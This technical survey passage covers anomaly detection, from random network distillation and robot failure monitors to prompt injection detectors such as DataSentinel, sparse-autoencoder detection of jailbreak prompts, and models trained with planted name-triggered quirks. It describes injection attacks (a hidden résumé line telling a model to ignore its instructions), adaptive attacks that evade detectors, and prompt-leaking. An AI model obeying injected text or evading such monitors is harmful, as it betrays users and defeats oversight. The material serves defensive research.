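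A small example shows how the kernels interact. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the only training point is 0. Both kernels are Gaussian, with the form $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2L^2)$. The length scale $L$ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs become unrelated. Write $a$ for the predictor's kernel between 0 and the new input, and $r$ for the target's. The formula becomes

$$s = 1 - 2ar + a^2.$$

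For an input at 2, a length scale of 1 gives $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, and a length scale of 10 gives $e^{-0.02}$, or about 0.98. The table also includes an input at 0.5, which can represent a new normal input close to the training point:

| Predictor's length scale | Target's length scale | Score at 0.5 | Score at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.23 | 1.70 |
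| 10 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.96 |

In the first row, the target's value at 2 has little to do with its value at 0, so the predictor has almost no useful information and the score is close to 1, the error from always guessing zero. In the second row, the target hardly changes between 0 and 2, and the predictor's kernel correctly reflects this, so the score is only 0.04. The predictor's kernel matches the target's in both rows, so both scores are exact Bayesian variances.

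In the third row, the predictor's kernel still implies little change between 0 and 2, but the target changes a lot. The predictor returns 98 percent of the value it learned at 0, which has almost no relation to the correct value at 2. This is worse than predicting zero, so the score rises to 1.70. The score depends on both kernels, since it differs between the second and third rows, which share a predictor kernel, and between the first and third, which share a target kernel.

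A detector can still catch an input with a low score, because engineers set the threshold relative to the scores of normal inputs. In the second row, the input 2 scores about 16 times as high as the input 0.5. But this ratio holds only if the predictor is perfectly trained. If incomplete training left errors of around 0.05 on normal inputs, the detector would miss an input that scored 0.04 but still catch one that scored 0.98.

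With more training points, even a perfect predictor can rank inputs badly. Suppose the training points are −2 and 2, so that the inputs 0 and 4 are both at a distance of 2 from the nearest one. With both length scales at 10, the score is 0.0065 at 4 but only 0.0008 at 0, because the predictor can interpolate between the two training points. The gap between them corresponds to the empty middle of the ring. With both length scales at 1, the scores are almost equal, 0.98 at 4 and 0.96 at 0.

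### A target made of random waves

Jeong and colleagues trace the problem to the similarity of the two networks. They break the target's values on the training data into patterns, some of which the predictor learns more easily than others. Each pattern contributes to the remaining training error in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\right)^2 q_i.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is large if the predictor learns pattern $i$ easily, $q_i$ is the amount of that pattern in the target, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a small penalty that keeps the predictor from fitting the data exactly. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the factor in front of $q_i$ is about 0.0001 for an easy pattern with $\lambda_i = 10$ and 0.25 for a hard one with $\lambda_i = 0.1$. Hard patterns leave an error only if the target contains them, and a target with the same design as the predictor tends to consist mostly of patterns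 that the predictor learns easily. The formula covers only the training inputs, though Jeong and colleagues argue that the same structure affects the error on other inputs.

Their remedy replaces the random network with random cosine waves. Output $j$ of the new target is

$$g_j(x) = \sqrt{2}\,\cos(\omega_j\cdot x + b_j).$$

A program draws the frequencies $\omega_j$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\alpha$ and the shifts $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. Averaged over these random choices, the target has a Gaussian kernel with length scale $\alpha$. Engineers can therefore set the length scale directly, whereas a random network's length scale is a by-product of its design. The new target also takes less storage, with 192 fixed numbers instead of 8,512 in a small example with two-dimensional inputs.

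Setting $\alpha$ too low causes false alarms. In the last row of the table above, the target changes so quickly that the predictor fails even at 0.5, and the score there is almost as high as at 2. If $\alpha$ is too high, the target becomes easy to copy everywhere. Jeong and colleagues saw both effects on two-dimensional artificial data, where low values gave noisy scores and high values blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar areas. Kernels of other shapes worked about as well as the Gaussian. Increasing the number of outputs from 4 to 64 raised the correlation between actual scores and the formula from about 0.65 to 0.97.

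In the main tests, Jeong and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on recorded data from simulated walking and running robots, using the score to penalize unfamiliar actions. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 100 is an expert, agents using the new target averaged 87.8 over 18 datasets, compared with 82.5 for ordinary RND and 85.9 for distributional RND, an earlier variant that uses several random targets. On six maze tasks, the averages were 76.6 for the new target, 61.0 for ordinary RND and 76.0 for distributional RND.

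The score also helped agents explore. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, agents with the new target kept improving after the others had levelled off. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, only the new method reached 80 percent success within the training budget.

These results are indirect evidence about anomaly detection, because an agent's performance also depends on how it uses the score. Jeong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the size of the penalty separately for each recorded dataset. They later proposed a simpler rule for $\alpha$ based on the median distance between training inputs. Setting $\alpha$ to half that distance did about as well as the full search on 10 of 17 datasets. Trying a half, a third and a fifth of the distance was enough to do so on all 17, but this still requires a way to choose among the three.

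The new target does not solve what researchers call the noisy TV problem, in which an agent cannot stop watching a screen of random static because it never becomes predictable. A detector would flag such inputs again and again. Suppose ten of a system's inputs contain only random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two observations of the same situation then have an average kernel value of

$$\left(1+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\right)^{-10/2}.$$

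With $\alpha = \sigma$, this is 0.004, so the target's outputs for the two observations are almost unrelated. With $\alpha = 10\sigma$, it is 0.91, but the target may also be insensitive to differences that matter. Jeong and colleagues suggest using a long length scale for the noisy inputs and a short one for the rest. This requires knowing which inputs are noisy.

### Warning that a robot is about to fail

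Robots that learn from human demonstrations can fail when a scene differs from the ones they learned from. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that uses RND to predict such failures. Each robot runs a generative model that takes camera images and the robot's position and samples a short sequence of actions from a learned distribution.

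Römer and colleagues apply RND to the output of the robot's own image encoder, the part of the model that summarizes the camera images. Differences that the encoder ignores therefore cannot raise the score. Because the encoder is already trained, the predictor needs only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The predictor has six layers and the target four, so that the predictor can copy the target well on normal data. The monitor adds up the scores over a short window because these robots can often recover from a brief anomaly.

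An unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure, so FIPER also measures how uncertain the robot's next actions are. At each step, it samples a batch of possible action sequences and calculates their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading because it is high even when the robot has two equally good plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Entropy stays low in that case because the plans fall into two clear groups. FIPER raises an alarm only if both the RND score and the entropy exceed their thresholds.

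The tests covered five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The researchers provoked failures by changing the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope, for example. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the failed runs that a monitor flags and the successful runs that it does not flag, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the maximum length of a run:

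| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER (RND and entropy) | 0.78 | 30% |
| Entropy alone | 0.74 | 25% |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 35% |
| STAC | 0.68 | 42% |
| RND on observations alone | 0.67 | 18% |
| RND on actions | 0.62 | 34% |
| Distance to clusters of normal observations | 0.61 | 9% |

logpZO learns the distribution of normal observations and flags atypical ones, and STAC checks whether the robot's successive plans agree with each other. RND alone was about as accurate as either and gave earlier warnings. Some of that speed came from flagging almost everything. On the T-shaped object, RND raised its alarms after 2 percent of the maximum time, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.55. Adding RND to the entropy score raised the average accuracy by four percentage points, so most of FIPER's performance came from the entropy.

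FIPER caught 91 percent of failures but flagged 35 percent of successful runs. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not apply to the type of threshold used for these figures. With a threshold that the proof covers, FIPER flagged 16 percent of successful runs, including runs in altered conditions, but it caught only 72 percent of failures and raised alarms later. The researchers also chose each monitor's window length and threshold type by its results on the same tasks, so all the figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic.

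RND did worse in a later comparison. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested monitors on vision-language-action models, which control a robot according to written instructions. They applied RND to the model's internal representation of its next action, rather than to its observations, and adapted it to use data from failed runs as well. Their own monitor, Hide-and-Seek, learns from runs labelled as successes or failures. Its training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, and the scores after the sharpest rise in a failed run above those before it. The table shows balanced accuracy on tasks that were in the monitors' training data and on new ones:

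| Robot model and setting | RND, known tasks | RND, new tasks | Hide-and-Seek, known tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real robot, cubes | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real robot, kitchen | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

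On new tasks in simulation, RND performed close to chance. logpZO, which had performed about as well as RND in Römer and colleagues' tests, beat it in nine of these ten comparisons. The two teams gave RND different inputs, so this result does not directly contradict the earlier one. FIPER's entropy score also did worse here, with a balanced accuracy between 0.59 and 0.67 in the simulated tests.

Any detector of unfamiliar inputs has difficulty with new tasks, because even a successful run looks unfamiliar. A robot can also fail in a familiar scene, such as when an object slips from its grip. Hide-and-Seek avoids both problems by learning what failure looks like, but it needs recordings of failures. Römer and colleagues designed FIPER to work without such recordings, because provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and no collection of recorded failures will cover everything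 that can go wrong.

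## A language model asked to repeat a secret key

The anomalies in the previous sections mostly came from another dataset or arose by chance, but in a prompt injection attack, someone writes the anomaly on purpose. The target is an application that joins an instruction to data from an outside source, such as a web page or an email, and gives both to a language model as a single text called a prompt. The model can't reliably tell the instruction from the data, so if the data contain another instruction, it may follow that one instead of the application's.

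*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that screens job applicants with a language model. The company asks the model whether an applicant has three years of experience with a certain programming tool, then includes the text of the résumé. An applicant can add a line to the résumé telling the model to ignore its instructions and answer yes. A human reader won't notice the line if it is in white letters on a white background.

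Selvi (2022) reports in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* that Jon Cefalu told OpenAI about prompt injection in May 2022 and that Riley Goodside made it public that September. The software developer Simon Willison compared it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a user's text as a command. Programmers have a dependable fix for SQL injection, but nobody has found one for prompt injection. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *LongPIBench* that 61 percent of attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded when the injected text was attributed to an authority, such as conference organizers.

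### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection checks the data with a separate prompt:

1. Choose a random string, such as seven letters, as the secret key.
2. Tell a language model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, and put the data after this instruction.
3. Search the model's output for the key. If it is missing, flag the data as contaminated.

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) gave their detection model a sentence praising a film, and it returned the key. When they added an instruction to classify a second review as positive or negative, the model returned only the word "negative".

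Like the output of a random network, the key has no meaning outside the test. But engineers don't have to train the model on normal data, because a general language model can already repeat a string. Known-answer detection also tests whether a text contains instructions, rather than whether it is unfamiliar. The model can still repeat the key when the text is on an obscure subject, but an instruction within the text competes with the instruction to repeat the key. The result is either pass or fail, so an operator has no threshold to adjust.

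Liu and colleagues credit the idea to a 2022 post on Twitter by Yohei Nakajima. They took the wording of their instruction and the seven-character key from the 2023 benchmark, which had mostly the same authors.

That benchmark tested known-answer detection with GPT-4 on seven main tasks, such as summarizing a text or recognizing spam. Against the benchmark's strongest attack, the method missed 0 to 12 percent of contaminated texts, depending on the main task. It raised false alarms on only one task, recognizing hate speech, where it flagged 7 percent of clean texts. Asking GPT-4 directly whether a text was safe to pass on caught every attack but also flagged 15 to 93 percent of clean texts. A detector that flags text with low probability under a language model missed at least 77 percent of attacks, because injected instructions are usually fluent sentences.

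Some simpler attacks were harder to catch. When the main task was correcting grammar, known-answer detection missed 53 to 86 percent of the texts from three of them. These texts did not override the instruction to repeat the key, but they often overrode the instruction to correct grammar. GPT-4 answered the injected task correctly for 75 to 92 percent of the texts that passed. A model can therefore pass the check and fail at the main task on the same text, because the instruction before the text is different. Liu and colleagues suggested looking for a detection instruction that injected text would override more easily.

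### Training a model to fail

DataSentinel keeps the instruction and changes the model. If $g$ is the detection model, $s_d$ the instruction to repeat the key $k$, and $\Vert$ means joining two texts, the rule is

$$x \text{ is contaminated if } k \notin g(s_d \,\Vert\, x).$$

A detection model that repeated the key whatever text followed would miss every attack, so it would be as useless as the certificates that return zero for all inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore train the detection model to be more vulnerable to prompt injection and leave the main model unchanged.

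They also tested the opposite choice, using two models that other researchers had trained to resist injected instructions. As detectors, these models missed 99 and 95 percent of texts that an attacker had optimized to evade detection. Only 4 or 5 percent of the missed texts made the same model carry out the injected task, but the texts still lowered accuracy at the main task, from 0.65 to 0.45 for one model and from 0.70 to 0.50 for the other.

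The training uses the loss on the key. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text $x$, the key loss is

$$L_g(x) = -\sum_{i} \log p_g\big(k_i \mid s_d \,\Vert\, x \,\Vert\, k_{<i}\big),$$

where $k_i$ is the key's $i$-th token and $k_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. If the key has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.04. If it gives each a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 9.2.

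Training lowers the average key loss on clean texts $x_t$ and raises it on contaminated texts $x_c$:

$$\min_g \Big[\beta\,\overline{L_g(x_t)} - \overline{L_g(x_c)}\Big].$$

The bars denote averages, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the clean texts. The usual method uses only the first term. The second term makes the model fail on anomalies, but only on the kinds of attack in the training data.

To cover stronger attacks, Liu and colleagues generate the contaminated texts by simulating an attacker who knows the detector. This attacker looks for a text that solves

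$$\max_{x_c}\big[-L_g(x_c) - \alpha\, M(x_c)\big].$$

$M(x_c)$ is the main model's loss on the answer the attacker wants, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The first term favors texts after which the detection model still repeats the key, and the second favors texts that divert the main model. Without the second term, a harmless text would be the best solution.

Putting the two problems together gives a minimax problem, in which the detector minimizes what the attacker maximizes:

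$$\min_g \Big[\;\overline{\max_{x_c}\big(-L_g(x_c) - \alpha\, M(x_c)\big)} + \beta\,\overline{L_g(x_t)}\;\Big].$$

An exact solution is out of reach, so the training alternates between the two sides. Liu and colleagues start with 500 summarization tasks and run three rounds of these steps:

1. Pick one task at random as the injected task and treat the other 499 as main tasks.
2. Search for a string of tokens to place between the clean text and the injected task, so that the detection model repeats the key and the main model carries out the injected task.
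3. Update the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key on the resulting texts but still repeats it on clean ones.

Using one string for all 499 texts avoids a separate search for each. The simulated attacker also knows the key, which a real attacker would not. Training took about three hours on one rented graphics processor and cost 90 cents.

### Results on existing attacks

The evaluation covered seven main tasks, nine injected tasks, six language models and nine existing attacks. Seven of the injected tasks were the same as the main tasks. The other two were making the application refuse to work and making it reveal its own instruction. In six of the attacks, people wrote the text that introduces the injected task. In the other three, a program optimized the contaminated text. This gave 35,700 contaminated texts, compared with 700 clean ones.

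DataSentinel's false positive rate was close to 0, and its false negative rate was at most 0.07 for any combination of attack and tasks. Plain known-answer detection reached a false positive rate of 0.10 on some main tasks and a false negative rate of 0.21 on one injected task. The table shows averages over the seven tasks, with misses measured on the strongest of the optimized attacks. All the detectors in it use the same language model, Mistral-7B:

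| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Known-answer detection without training | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Classifier trained against simulated attacks | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Classifier trained on one fixed attack | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Asking the model whether the text contains injected instructions | 0.95 | 0.26 |

Both classifiers learned to label texts as clean or contaminated. One had the same alternating training as DataSentinel but still flagged about half of the clean texts, so most of DataSentinel's advantage seems to come from the auxiliary task rather than the simulated attacks.

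If 1 text in 1,000 is contaminated, the rates in the table imply that about 1 percent of alarms from plain known-answer detection would be real, compared with about 40 percent for DataSentinel. The DataSentinel figure is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm among 700 clean texts.

A check took 1.6 seconds, while the main model took 15.3 seconds to process a text. A smaller detection model with about a billion parameters cut the check to 0.7 seconds and missed 1 percent of attacks.

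### When an attacker wants the auxiliary task to succeed

A detector's false negative rate can understate the risk from an attacker. If anomalies arise by chance, a detector that misses 1 percent of them in a representative test will miss about 1 percent in use. But an attacker can try many texts on a copy of the detector and send only one that passes. If each text independently had a 1 percent chance of passing, 300 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of finding one. For this reason, Willison argues that a defence that works 99 percent of the time is not good enough for security.

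Overgeneralization also becomes more dangerous, because an attacker has a reason to search for inputs like the strange image that Bouman and Heskes constructed. The AUROC doesn't measure this risk, because it averages over a fixed set of anomalies, and an attacker may need to find only one input that evades detection and can be reused.

An attacker has about a 1 in 8 billion chance of guessing a key of seven random capital letters. But a contaminated text also passes if the detection model can still repeat the key, and keeping the key secret doesn't prevent that.

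Liu and colleagues tested this with three adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with the detector in mind. They wrote two by hand. For the third, a program optimized the whole text with full access to both models and to the detection instruction, but not to the key. The injected task was always to judge whether a review was positive or negative. The table shows false negative rates, including those of a version of DataSentinel that learned from one simple attack instead of simulated adaptive ones:

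| Adaptive attack | Known-answer detection | Trained on one simple attack | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handwritten attack | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Second handwritten attack | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Optimized, six different main tasks | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Optimized, main task also judging reviews | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The detector trained on one simple attack did worse than the untrained detector against both handwritten attacks. This agrees with Valdenegro-Toro's objection to training on examples of anomalies. DataSentinel did much better in the first three rows, although it was trained on only one kind of task and a restricted form of attack.

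These tests cover only the adaptive attacks that Liu and colleagues thought of and the optimization methods available to them. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) later found that contaminated inputs can pass known-answer detection.

Detecting an attack doesn't always defeat the attacker either. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the application still can't process a flagged text unless someone recovers the clean version. An attacker who only wants to stop the application from reading a document may therefore succeed even if the attack is detected.

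### When the injected task matches the main task

DataSentinel missed 87 percent of the optimized texts when the main task and the injected task were both to judge reviews. In that case, the attacker can succeed just by changing the review so that the main model judges it wrongly, without making the model switch tasks. Texts altered in this way are called adversarial examples and are notoriously hard to detect. If the text contains no instruction, the detection model has only its own instruction to follow, so it repeats the key.

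The same thing can happen when an application answers questions from documents. An attacker who wants a wrong answer can insert a false statement, which looks like any other statement in the data. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of attack succeeded 81 percent of the time without a defence and 44 percent with DataSentinel. Recognizing the false statement would require knowing the facts, and asking a model to repeat a key does not test whether it knows them.

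DataSentinel may also mistake harmless instructions for an attack, for example when someone pastes a document into a chatbot along with a note on how to process it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detector could use more context, such as the earlier conversation. Willison gives the related example of a translation service that could not translate an article about prompt injection because of its prompt injection filter.

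### Comparisons in 2026

Two comparisons from October 2026 do not include known-answer detection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tests trained classifiers, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tests detectors that use a model's internal activations. DataSentinel did much worse in several earlier comparisons than in its original evaluation. At least two of these earlier comparisons come from teams that include developers of DataSentinel, so they are not fully independent, but those teams had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

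Geng and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 13 collections of texts. On short passages with questions, it hardly affected the application's answers when there was no attack, but it let many attacks through. On one such collection, 15 percent of attacks succeeded when they used a standard handwritten text, 47 percent when they plainly stated the injected task, and 78 percent when a second language model kept rewriting the text in response to the defence. No attacks succeeded on the tasks from the 2023 benchmark, which DataSentinel's own evaluation had also used.

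DataSentinel raised false alarms on long texts. The application gives no answer when a text is flagged, so in a task that required finding the right passage in a long document, its score without an attack fell from 1.00 to 0.08 when DataSentinel checked the documents first. DataSentinel also gave little protection to some agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It reduced the success rate of attacks from 42 to 32 percent on one set of agent tasks and from 40 to 39 percent on another.

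Liu and colleagues found the same problem with long texts in *LongPIBench*. Earlier tests had mostly used texts of up to a few hundred tokens, while theirs ran from thousands to tens of thousands. They used 100 artificial documents of each type:

| Documents | Known-answer detection, false positive rate | DataSentinel, false positive rate | DataSentinel, false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
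| Résumés | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Email threads | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Code changes | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

Plain known-answer detection flagged every document, clean or not. Results were similar on real documents, where DataSentinel flagged between 63 and 100 percent of the clean ones. This is probably because the instruction to repeat the key is hard to follow when thousands of tokens come after it. The auxiliary task is then too difficult even on normal inputs, so failure no longer indicates an attack.

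Splitting a document into shorter segments did not solve this. If a detector flagged a document whenever it flagged any segment, and each of 50 segments had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag about 39 percent of clean documents. For most detectors in the comparison, shorter segments reduced missed attacks but increased false alarms.

DataSentinel's error rates also depend on where the text comes from. *AlignSentinel* (2026), which covers several application areas, reports that DataSentinel's false positive rate ranged from 0 to 48 percent for indirect attacks, which arrive in outside data, and from 18 to 66 percent for direct attacks, which arrive in the user's input. The false negative rate ranged from 0 to 31 percent for indirect attacks and from 31 to 73 percent for direct attacks. Users normally give instructions, which may explain many of the false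 alarms on their input.

DataSentinel also missed most attempts to make an application reveal its hidden instructions, catching only 38.3 percent in tests reported in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026). Its original evaluation included one attack with this aim, and DataSentinel caught every example. The later tests used a wider set of requests, many of which simply ask for the hidden text, without the kind of wording that would divert the detection model from repeating the key.

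## A model that rebuilds a language model's internal activations

DataSentinel gives a language model an instruction and checks what the model writes. Another approach examines the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model processes a text. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Engineers can train a second network to rebuild these activations on ordinary text. If the second network fails on a new text, the language model may be in an unfamiliar state. This check can run before the model starts to answer, and in principle it could catch inputs that look ordinary but that the model processes unusually.

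### Rebuilding from a few features

The second network is often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers use mainly to interpret language models. It describes each activation as a combination of features, which are directions that ideally correspond to single concepts. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ contains the strength of each feature, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimize

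$$\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, so the network learns to use only a few at a time. An SAE has many more features than an activation has numbers, so without the penalty it could learn to copy any activation. The penalty therefore replaces the narrow middle layer of an ordinary autoencoder.

This gives two possible signs of an anomaly: a large reconstruction error and a large number of active features. Suppose activations have three numbers and an SAE has learned the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), only one of which is active at a time in ordinary text. Ignoring the small distortion that the penalty causes, it gives these results:

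| Activation | Rebuilt as | Squared error | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0), ordinary | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0, 3), new direction | (2, 0, 0) | 9 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0), new combination | (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The error reveals the new direction and the count reveals the new combination. Neither can reveal an anomaly whose activation is (2, 0, 0).

TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features. The number of active features is fixed in advance, so it can't serve as a warning.

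### Typos, Shakespeare and jailbreaks

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined both signs in an "energy score":

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature active on 1 percent of training examples has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, while one active on half has a weight of 0. The second term measures how unusual the active features are, so only the first measures failure to rebuild the activation.

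It is hard to say what is out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the internet. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. They then added typos to new stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing capitals. When every word had a typo, the model's sixth layer activated almost 30 percent more features than on clean text.

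The table shows how well the energy score separated clean stories from stories with typos in 20 or 80 percent of their words. Mahalanobis distance, like the D-statistic in quality control, measures how far a point is from the centre of the normal data relative to the data's spread, and entropy measures uncertainty.

| AUROC | 20% of words | 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
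| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

These figures are for the combined score, so they don't show how much the reconstruction error contributed. A threshold two standard deviations above the normal mean flagged 2.3 percent of clean stories and missed 0.2 percent of heavily altered ones. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cut false alarms to 0.2 percent but increased the share of heavily altered stories missed to 11.4 percent.

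The score also varied with style, averaging 528 on the training stories, 558 on fairly modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare. On Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 80 percent of words raised the mean from 772 to 859, but the scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's much larger and more varied training data, which probably included many typos.

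To see whether the shift affected the main task, the researchers added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many subjects. Typos in 5 percent of words lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions that models had seen in training, typos in 75 percent of words lowered accuracy from 53.7 to 46.3 percent and raised the number of active features by about 10 percent.

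These figures are averages, like the accuracies in Deng and colleagues' rotation tests, so they do not show whether the number of features or the energy score can identify the questions a model will get wrong. Errors may also begin before the shift is easy to detect. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini lost about 7 percentage points when 5 percent of words had typos, and only 6 more when 75 percent did.

Suresh and colleagues came closer to predicting individual failures when they tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something it should refuse. Of 9,938 jailbreak prompts, 46 percent worked on Llama, and the successful prompts activated more features at the last token than the unsuccessful ones. A detector using only extra active features flagged 67 percent of the successful prompts, but also 32 percent of the unsuccessful ones. Every prompt was a jailbreak, so the test did not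 measure how often the detector would flag ordinary requests.

### A detector that keeps only the features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs on image classifiers instead of language models. Its detector, SAID, works as follows:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the classifier's activations at each of several layers, using normal images.
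2. For each layer $l$ and class $c$, store the average feature list $\mu_{c,l}$ of the training images.
3. For a new image, let the classifier predict a class $\hat{c}$, and compute the feature list $z_l$ at each layer.
4. Average the cosine similarity between $z_l$ and $\mu_{\hat{c},l}$ over the set of layers $L$:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat{c},l}\rVert}.$$

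A low similarity indicates an anomaly. SAID rebuilds activations only to learn the features, and it doesn't use the decoder $D$ after training. It therefore doesn't detect anomalies through failure at an auxiliary task.

The researchers tested SAID on two networks trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and the older ResNet-50. They compared it with seven other detectors on eight image collections with unfamiliar content. The table compares SAID with the best other detector in each row:

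| AUROC | SAID, ViT | Best other, ViT | SAID, ResNet-50 | Best other, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight collections | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.986 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.925 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| SSB-Hard | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.643 | 0.725 |

SSB-Hard contains classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet. With the threshold set to pass 95 percent of normal images, SAID on the ViT missed 84 percent of the SSB-Hard images but only 3.5 percent of the digits. SAID also had the best average on three collections of ImageNet classes in altered form, such as photographs with added noise.

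Part of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers. Textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, which many detectors ignore. A detector that measures the distance to the most similar training images gained more from the additional layers than SAID did, though it still scored lower.

### Models with a planted quirk

An input can also look ordinary while the model processes it abnormally. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The model might predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to tell such cases apart by looking inside the model.

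Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested this idea at the research group EleutherAI in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

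A detector could pass this test just by detecting the name, so the researchers used 16 names for each role. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with other names. In most tasks, the extra names made detection harder, which suggests that the detectors had partly relied on the name.

The team tried many detectors. Some measured how far activations were from normal ones, and others estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer. For Llama, they also used TopK SAEs trained on the original model, before it learned the quirks. One SAE score counted active features that had never been active on the trusted questions, another measured the features' distance from their normal values, and neither used the reconstruction error.

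The table shows results for all the detectors together:

| AUROC | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Positive or negative | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The SAE count separated the two roles almost perfectly in arithmetic, but its average AUROC over all tasks on Llama was only 0.737, about the same as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations (0.741). The two detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the SAE apparently added little information. The count did slightly better when Bob's rule happened to give the right answer (0.747) than when it gave a wrong one (0.715), so it was not simply detecting wrong answers.

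On some tasks, Llama had not learned the quirk, so there was nothing to detect. The population task is also weak evidence, because the correct answers changed from all true on the easy questions to all false on the hard ones. The task of judging texts gives clearer evidence of failure, because Llama had learned to behave differently there and most detectors still did little better than chance.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that detection usually failed when the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob was small compared with the overall spread of the activations. However, measuring this distance requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

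### Large errors on ordinary text

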